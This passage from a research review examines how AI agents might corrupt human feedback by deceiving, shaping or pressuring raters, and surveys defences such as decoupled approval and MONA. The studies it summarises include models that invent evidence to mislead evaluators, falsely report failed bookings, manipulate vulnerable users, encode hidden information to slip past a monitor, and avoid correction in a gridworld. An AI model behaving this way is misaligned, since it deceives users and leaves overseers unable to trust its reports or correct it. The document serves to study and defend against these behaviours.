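Periodically relearning Bob's values may not help in that last case, because he will keep confirming the values the system has preserved. Relying on a person's initial judgement does not remove every reason to change them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants to be a poet although the life would make him unhappy. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes someone who dislikes being a poet.

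Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence in some case or is too cautious. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that condition.

They also prove that maximising the ratings sometimes requires influencing the person. Suppose the agent can make one permanent change to the person's values, in a world without randomness. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, then every policy that maximises the ratings over a long enough period makes the change. Shorter planning periods remove this incentive but can create others. A system that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later.

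The analysis assumes that the designers know all of the person's possible values and how the agent's actions change them, and that some action counts as doing nothing. It also adds up ratings from different versions of Bob as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues argue that real designers, who know much less, face an even harder problem. Even designers who knew everything about both versions of Bob would still have to decide which one to listen to.

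Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on psychology and economics to argue that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, so a settled judgement may not exist beforehand. For example, people are more likely to choose a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

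This weakens the claim that questions asked before any physical action are safe. Zhang and colleagues' robot could ask whether it may "use the carpet" or "leave dirt on the carpet", and a user with no firm view might answer the two questions differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the environment may contain no fact for the question to reveal. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict at once. An agent could therefore change a rating by appealing to a wish for convenience without changing the rater's deeper values. Kanwal and Tran think some influence on preferences is unavoidable, so they want designers to govern how AI systems influence them over time. Their framework builds on earlier evidence about people and doesn't show how strongly a given agent would influence a given rater.

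### Deceiving, shaping and pressuring

A simple model of an objection separates the ways an agent can change what a rater reports. Suppose a rater objects when the harm she believes has occurred outweighs the cost of objecting:

Σ over s of B(s | o) H_θ(s) > C

B(s | o) is again her belief about what happened, given what she has seen. H_θ(s) is how harmful she considers s, given her values and her sense of what is normal. C is the burden of objecting, in time, effort, embarrassment or fear, measured on the same scale as the harm.

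- Deceiving means changing o or B so that her estimate of what happened becomes less accurate in a way that lowers the penalty.
- Shaping means changing H_θ, so that she judges the same events by different values or expectations.
- Pressuring means changing C, so that she reports less harm than she believes has occurred.

Suppose the agent has destroyed the folder, the rater would put the harm at 20, and an objection costs her 5:

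| Influence | Belief that the folder is gone | Harm if it is gone | Cost of objecting | Does she object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Deceiving | 10% | 20 | 5 | No |
| Shaping | 100% | 0 | 5 | No |
| Pressuring | 100% | 20 | 25 | No |

The agent might deceive the rater by suppressing the warning, shape her views by persuading her that old files are clutter, or pressure her by answering every objection with a long argument. If she were deceived, she would object on seeing the disk, and if she were pressured, she would object if she could do so without having to argue. But if the agent had persuaded her that losing the folder does no harm, she would not object in either case, so no one could tell from her answers alone that the agent had influenced her.

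Some changes to a rater's beliefs, values or costs don't corrupt the data. Truthfully telling her that the files were duplicates makes her belief more accurate. A good explanation of why backups matter may change what she values, and she may be glad of it. An agent can also steer a penalty without changing any of the three, by choosing a lenient manager. Riggability covers that case and all three forms of influence, as long as the agent can predict their effect on the penalty.

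Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns deceiving and holds the rater's values fixed. Carroll and colleagues' model centres on shaping, although θ is broad enough to include false beliefs and fear as well. None of this work has a comparable theory of pressuring. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest, because it models how burdensome each form of feedback is for the person and how likely the person is to provide it. The method assumes that this likelihood doesn't depend on the time or the state of the world. An agent that wears a rater down breaks that assumption, and because the method treats actions as harmless until someone objects, the rater's silence keeps the penalty at zero.

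## What do experiments show about AI systems deceiving, shaping and pressuring raters?

The most informative test of a learned penalty would use human raters and a system that learned from their feedback to manipulate them. Few experiments have both. Many use a language model in place of human raters, which is cheaper and exposes nobody to harmful advice. Others instruct an AI system to persuade or mislead people, which measures what it can do but not what it would learn to do from feedback.

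A simulated robot hand was an early example of an AI system learning a trick from real people's feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained the hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand sometimes moved between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people approved.

### Wrong answers that people approve

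In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers never asked for deception. They rewarded answers to the questions using one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs in roughly that way.

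People judged the results before and after this training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that people approved | Mistaken verdicts overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
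| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only cases the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters weren't putting in less effort, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

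Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and made up statistics that raters found authoritative. Its programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

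Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the deception from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from ordinary-looking rewards to mislead.

However, the training may have been less ordinary than it looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut each story to a small fraction of its length. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the stories, so they could not assess whether answers were correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

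The original result seems fragile. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they brought back the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier combination of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

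The first author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had also worked without the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. A strict limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

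They did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But normal training might not produce such models. If neither the model nor its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the main thing training can improve is how plausible the answers sound. A rater who judges side effects only from an agent's own report may be similarly unable to tell whether the report is accurate. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often deception arises when raters and reward models have the information they need.

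### Simulated users who reward bad advice

People also differ in how easily a system can win them over. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate the users.

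The experiments covered four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user is tempted to do something harmful and wants encouragement. In one conversation, a chef who has previously overdosed asks about taking heroin before a food critic visits, and the trained model calls it a great idea.
- **Bookings.** The model tries to book something with a tool that returns an error. The user can't see the error, and the trained model reports a successful booking.
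- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. The trained model plays down the danger, the user skips the dose and enjoys it, and later replies get better ratings.
- **Politics.** A user asks a loaded political question, and the trained model agrees strongly, however extreme the user's view.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown it outside some of the advice conversations. The false bookings are a clear case of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly exploited users' existing liking for agreement. The advice setting comes closer to shaping, because the model changes what the user does, and that experience then changes how the user rates it. But Williams and colleagues had arranged for the harmful choice to go well, which they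 acknowledge is unrealistic.

It would also be unrealistic for every user in therapy to reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The model could see a short history of each user, which described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give appropriate advice to everyone else.

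In one comparison, a chef named Mateo said he had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When his history described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

A random check can easily miss such targeting. If 2% of conversations involve vulnerable users, a sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none. Follow-up experiments in which half of the users were vulnerable suggest that the model could also learn to recognise vulnerable users from subtler cues, though sometimes less reliably. Paid raters are harder to target individually because a model usually has no information about who will rate it.

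### Attempts to stop the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. The models then did better on safety benchmarks, but their harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they trained the model away from the conversations the judge flagged. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the obvious cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

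In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success but taught the model to talk people out of booking. One simulated user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a short film or a trailer first. A user who no longer wants a pass won't complain about a failed booking. This behaviour is closer to shaping than to lying, and it was harder for the judge to recognise.

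Existing tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues also let the trained models reason privately before replying. They found some strategic reasoning about users, but more often found arguments that the harmful reply was justified. A monitor that looked only for a stated plan to manipulate someone would therefore miss many of these cases.

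### When training leads to exploitation

A flawed rater does not always make a model manipulative. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the users were vulnerable. A language model again produced all the ratings, and the models had to learn any manipulation from them.

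Larger models tended to exploit vulnerable users less than smaller ones did in the therapy setting, but more in the advice and politics settings. When the researchers changed the advice setting so that the model acted as a therapist, larger models no longer tended to do worse. Removing differences in writing style between vulnerable and other users brought the results closer to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better at following a cue to be careful, but also better at noticing when a user is looking for approval.

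Both size and safety training mattered. Two medium-sized models without safety training exploited users in therapy about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of its behaviour afterwards, since several models of different sizes started with no sign of exploitation and then diverged.

These models also had safe ways to please their users. In therapy and advice, for example, asking the user questions tended to raise the rating. If careful work can also satisfy the raters of a side-effect penalty, a model may learn that instead of concealment. The training method probably also made harmful behaviour less likely to be learned. It compared five replies to the same prompt, so it mainly reinforced behaviour that a model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead selected the best and worst of 160 conversations,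 which gave an unusual harmful reply more chance of influencing training.

The three researchers' judgements of harm agreed well with those of the language model used to measure it. They did not test whether real users would have given the same ratings as the simulated users, and their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, was small by current standards.

### Honest ratings with a misleading pattern

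Raters who judge every comparison sensibly can still produce data that reinforces something they don't want. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a model prepared for the experiment. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave some good answers that mentioned AI and some poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and human raters in a survey showed the same general preference.

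The raters chose the answers that mentioned AI because those answers were better. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. When GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar answers, it preferred the version without the word in 79% of cases.

Using the reward model to select the best of several answers also amplified nine other biases, including promoting brands, making sexist claims and expressing a wish for self-preservation. In a version where answers with and without the bias were equally good, the bias did not grow.

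The researchers built this pattern into the model rather than having it learn the pattern from feedback, so the experiment shows how training would amplify such a pattern, not how often one would arise. A side-effect penalty could go wrong similarly if an agent did its most careful work only when it also copied a user's private files. Raters who compared whole jobs would favour the careful ones, and the system might infer that copying the files was acceptable.

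### The flattering GPT-4o update

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

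The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had not asked the model to flatter anyone. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this reward, combined with several changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It is reasonable to think that user feedback contributed, but we can't tell from this episode how much.

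People's approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company gave these results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The account does not establish that the model changed anyone's beliefs or values. Many users may simply have enjoyed its agreement, as the simulated users in the therapy setting did. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which flattering chatbots supported users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did in the same situations. Users still trusted and preferred those chatbots. User ratings can reward a system for agreeing with people even if it tells them nothing false.

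### Raters who lose track of their own choices

Shaping should be easier if raters hold their preferences loosely, and one experiment suggests that they often do. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written responses, a typical task in feedback training. After some choices, Wu used the next page to show participants the response they had rejected, tell them it was the one they had selected, and ask them to justify it. No AI system was trying to influence the participants.

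Each of the 50 participants encountered four swaps. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The participants had little reason to care about these responses, and the page did not show the two responses side by side. Wu compares the result with earlier experiments in which people missed 87% of swaps involving faces but only 67% of those involving moral attitudes. Someone who would object strongly to losing a folder might notice if a system recorded the opposite, but someone with no firm view about old backups might not. An agent that told the second person "you said these could go" could get a confirmation they never intended to give.

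A swap shown after a choice can affect a person's later responses, even though it does not change a rating that the system has already stored correctly. In earlier research that Wu cites, people's later choices between faces followed the swapped choice, and swaps of political attitudes changed how people intended to vote.

Wu then estimated how much bad data it takes to damage a reward model. In simulations, reversing about one-sixth of the labels halved the strength of a small model's preference for better responses; for a larger model, it took about one-third. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy on the standard test by only about one percentage point, so developers might not notice. Reversing the closest comparisons did much more damage than reversing the clearest ones, so an agent could considerably damage a learned penalty by influencing only undecided raters.

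### Open and covert persuasion

AI systems can change people's minds when asked to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

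| Human persuaders | Change compared with a neutral chat | AI's additional change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

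The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. An AI system limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were poor at recognising inaccurate claims, and their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

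A long report full of confident claims about an agent's own work could likewise influence a rater's verdict, even if many of the claims were false. In the policy experiments, the effect faded from about 13 points immediately afterwards to about 2 points five to ten months later. That fading would do little to protect a learned penalty, because the system usually records a rating soon after the rater reads the report.

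Covert persuasion had a much smaller effect in a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

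Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. These percentage points are not directly comparable with the points on Hackenburg and colleagues' 100-point scale. The covert chatbot could argue for the policy only when the subject came up, so some people may have heard little of its argument.

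Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will easily change an electorate's views, but they apply less to raters. A rater has agreed to examine the agent's work, often with the agent's explanation beside it, so the agent already has the attention that a political chatbot would struggle to get.

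Persuasion is not always manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes giving people reasons they can inspect and reject from deceiving them. But raters may be unable to tell good evidence from bad.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the system either to support the theory or to argue against it, and allowed it to lie. It could substantially change beliefs in both directions. People rated the system they talked to as more informative and collaborative if it promoted the theory than if it argued against it.

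The experiment did not use those ratings for training, but doing so would have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Telling the system to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the change in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Little direct evidence on pressure

There is much less evidence of AI systems pressuring raters. None of these experiments showed a system learning from feedback to intimidate human raters, wear them down or make it harder for them to object. In theory, a system has a reason to do this, but we can't infer from the evidence of deception how easily it would learn to.

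Wu tested how AI models that act as raters respond to pressure. Each model chose between two responses, and the experimenter then challenged its choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Many of the same models had reliably corrected the experimenter when he calmly misstated their choice, so they could tell what they had chosen. This is direct evidence about systems that use AI raters, but the pressure came from a person following a script, and human raters may respond differently.

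Weaker evidence suggests that people sometimes don't object to things they have noticed. In Wu's human experiment, nine participants reported none of the swaps at the time but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have become suspicious only later, or found it awkward to object. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and nobody had threatened the participants.

Work that is hard to inspect can also be harder to object to. The tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' study made raters rely more on a few tests of their own, and a persuasive AI system can write far more than a person has time to check. But the raters who approved faulty programs had generally failed to find the errors, rather than finding them and staying silent, so these results fit deceiving better than pressuring.

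### From general feedback to side-effect penalties

None of the experiments described here trained a side-effect penalty and then measured whether an agent corrupted it by influencing the raters. The claim that an agent would do so is an extrapolation from the results of general feedback training.

The booking experiment is the closest comparison. An agent uses a tool to make a booking, the booking fails out of the user's sight, and the rating depends on what the agent writes. An agent that deleted a folder out of the user's sight would have a similar reason to conceal it.

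Some judgements about side effects should be harder to manipulate than a general rating. A user can check whether a folder still exists, however flattering the AI system is. People are also likely to have firmer views about losing their own work than about which of two unfamiliar responses is better. The 91% rate of missed swaps and the ratings from a simulated user who wants encouragement may therefore not apply directly to a learned penalty.

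Other side effects would be easier to hide. Someone who asks an agent to free disk space will probably look at how much space is free, but may not think to check a colleague's folder. The damage may also appear only after the user has rated the work. In those cases the rater knows less about the side effect than about the task, so the ratings may be accurate enough to train the agent on the task but not to train the penalty.

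## How can human feedback be protected from the agent being rated?

Designers can protect a penalty learned from human feedback by training the agent so that it gains nothing from influencing raters, or by making raters harder to influence. The difference matters most when the agent can predict how each rater will react. If raters catch nine out of ten kinds of misleading report, such an agent will write the tenth kind. But if the agent gains nothing from misleading raters, predicting their reactions better gives it no reason to mislead them.

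### Freezing the penalty before the agent acts

The simplest defence is to collect all the human judgements before the agent starts work. Raters might judge 10,000 past clean-up jobs. The designers then train a model to predict the raters' verdicts and stop updating it. An agent that later flatters a rater or wears her down gains nothing, however well it can predict her, because her opinion no longer affects the penalty.

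The agent may still control the frozen model's input. If the model rates harm from the agent's own report, a false claim that the folder held obsolete duplicates can mislead it just as it would mislead a person. Everitt and colleagues treat corrupting a reward function's input as a separate problem from changing the function itself. Freezing may even make the problem worse, because a frozen model can't learn to detect a repeated trick, as a person eventually might.

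A frozen model also keeps its original errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes an AI system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. If nobody emptied files in the 10,000 past jobs, the penalty for emptying them is a guess. People's views may also change, and a frozen penalty will still reflect the old ones, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.

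Retraining on new judgements can correct these errors, but it gives the agent a reason to influence the new judgements. Everitt and colleagues looked for a way to allow updates without creating that reason. Let R(s; θₜ) be the reward for state s under the rule in force at step t. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximise:

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

It can raise this total by making the later rules more lenient. The alternative is to score every future state by the present rule:

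R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

Making tomorrow's rule more lenient no longer adds to the agent's total reward. However, the agent may resist corrections, because a corrected agent would abandon its present plans. In one of Everitt and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the rule. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if today's rule will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

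This result assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own choices, which is rarely true of human opinions. For example, a rater who comes to disapprove of the agent may also revoke its access to the disk, so the agent has another reason to keep her happy.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep collecting feedback while the agent works, but separate the action that might corrupt the feedback from the action being rated. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It takes one, a, and asks the rater about the other, k. The approval δ(s, k) is the rater's judgment of how good k would be, including its long-term consequences.

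Suppose that action a leads to a state s′ in which something adds an amount c(s′) to whatever score the rater gives. The learning system then updates the policy's parameters θ by:

θ ← θ + α × [δ(s, k) + c(s′)] × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α sets the size of the update, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely. A high score therefore reinforces k, the action in the question, whatever the agent actually did. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the corruption contributes on average:

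E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every question cannot make them all more likely.

Suppose a rater would give 8 for compressing the logs and −10 for destroying the folder. Destroying the folder also speeds up her computer, which puts her in such a good mood that she adds 20 to the next score she gives. If she scores the action the agent took, destruction gets −10 + 20 = 10 and beats compression. Under decoupled approval, if the agent destroys the folder half the time, her mood adds 10 on average to her score for either action. Compression then averages 18 and destruction averages 0, so the gap is still 18 points and training favours compression.

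The proof assumes that the corruption is the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the score only for questions about those actions. Suppose that whenever the agent destroys the folder, it also persuades the rater that deleting old files is harmless. This adds 20 to her score for destruction but doesn't change her score for compression. If the agent destroys the folder with probability p, the average score for destruction is −10 + 20p. Training still favours compression while p is below 0.9, but favours destruction above that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method still works if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they had not proved it.

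Decoupling helps even less when the action is itself a message. A rater has to read a persuasive report to judge it, so asking for her feedback exposes her to the manipulation. An agent that can predict which wording will persuade her still gains from using it.

The experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks represents its feedback. The agent can move the blocks, which changes the feedback that the learning system reads. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

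| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
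| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient agents used the kind of update given above. The largest reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of single actions, which removed the incentive to set up tampering in advance. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. With policy gradients, decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that could not tamper with its feedback and moved the blocks only by accident.

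The rater was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was accurate by design, and the experiment included no human whose opinion the agent could change. Each result also averages only two training runs. A human rater would have to judge actions without ever seeing their results, which is a serious drawback when the question is whether an action has side effects.

### Learning what the rater would have said

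In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent can discover the right reward function but can't affect which one is right. One way to build such a process is to treat the rater's true judgement as a hidden fact and her answers as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she would consider the deletion harmful, and it sends a misleading report that would keep her from objecting 95% of the time whether or not she would. Her silence is then equally likely in both cases, so the agent's estimate stays at 50% and it hasn't gained permission by misleading her.

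This works only if the agent correctly models how the user's answers depend on her true judgement. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the true judgement, so designers have to specify it. If they assume that people always answer sincerely, the agent would accept an answer given under pressure. The agent may also dismiss a real correction as uninformative. And because it values information, it may itself pressure the user by questioning her forcefully.

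Armstrong and colleagues describe a different construction, based on a counterfactual, meaning a situation that could have happened but didn't. In their envelope example, if the agent must maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the description achieves nothing. In general, designers choose a harmless policy π₀ and use the verdict that would have followed from it:

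P(R | μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

As before, μ is the environment, h is a possible history, and R is a reward function. The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the gridworld where an agent asks its parents for career advice. The harmless policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct:

| What the parents would recommend | True value, ordinary agent | True value, counterfactual agent |
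| --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, both agents knew what the mother would say, but the ordinary agent still had to walk over and ask her before the answer counted. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the same choice of π₀ defined both its goal and the correct answer. If the designers had chosen a π₀ that goes to the father, his answers would have been correct instead.

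Predicting people well is an advantage here, because the agent must work out what they would have said. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn to do this if the causes of people's judgements are stable and work the same way in the actual and the imagined world. However, the agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under π₀. Suppose a rater objects to emptied files only because she has just seen the agent empty some. If the agent had been idle, she would never have thought of it, so her objection may not count.

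### Approving one step at a time

Much manipulation takes preparation. An agent might switch off a warning today so that a deletion looks harmless tomorrow, or answer every complaint at length so that the rater stops complaining next month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for such preparation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises:

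r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. The reward for switching off a warning depends on the overseer's judgement of that action, and does not increase if tomorrow's deletion succeeds.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of these, they trained versions of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks and gave both methods the same rewards.

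In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better results on separate, high-quality tests.

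In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. A monitoring model read everything and penalised mentions of nationality, but it missed this encoding. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

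The third environment was a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera with a box can score twice. With a perfect overseer, the MONA agent did the task properly, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. With a less accurate overseer, the MONA agent needed a longer planning horizon to succeed, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

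*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original project's released results for neural-network agents in this world. Agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA they never cheated, and they did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which scored actions by the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best version still produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

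Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses its current action, but note that it still has an incentive to control the overseer's judgement of that action. An agent that can predict the overseer will choose the proposal that sounds best, and letting it explain its proposals makes this easier. MONA therefore works well against gradual manipulation but does little to prevent manipulation through a single persuasive message. Farquhar and colleagues suggest keeping each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and it cannot do unacceptable harm by itself.

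The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, such as the AlphaGo program's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues judged this loss too great for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and correct their cheating.

### Rating after the consequences are known

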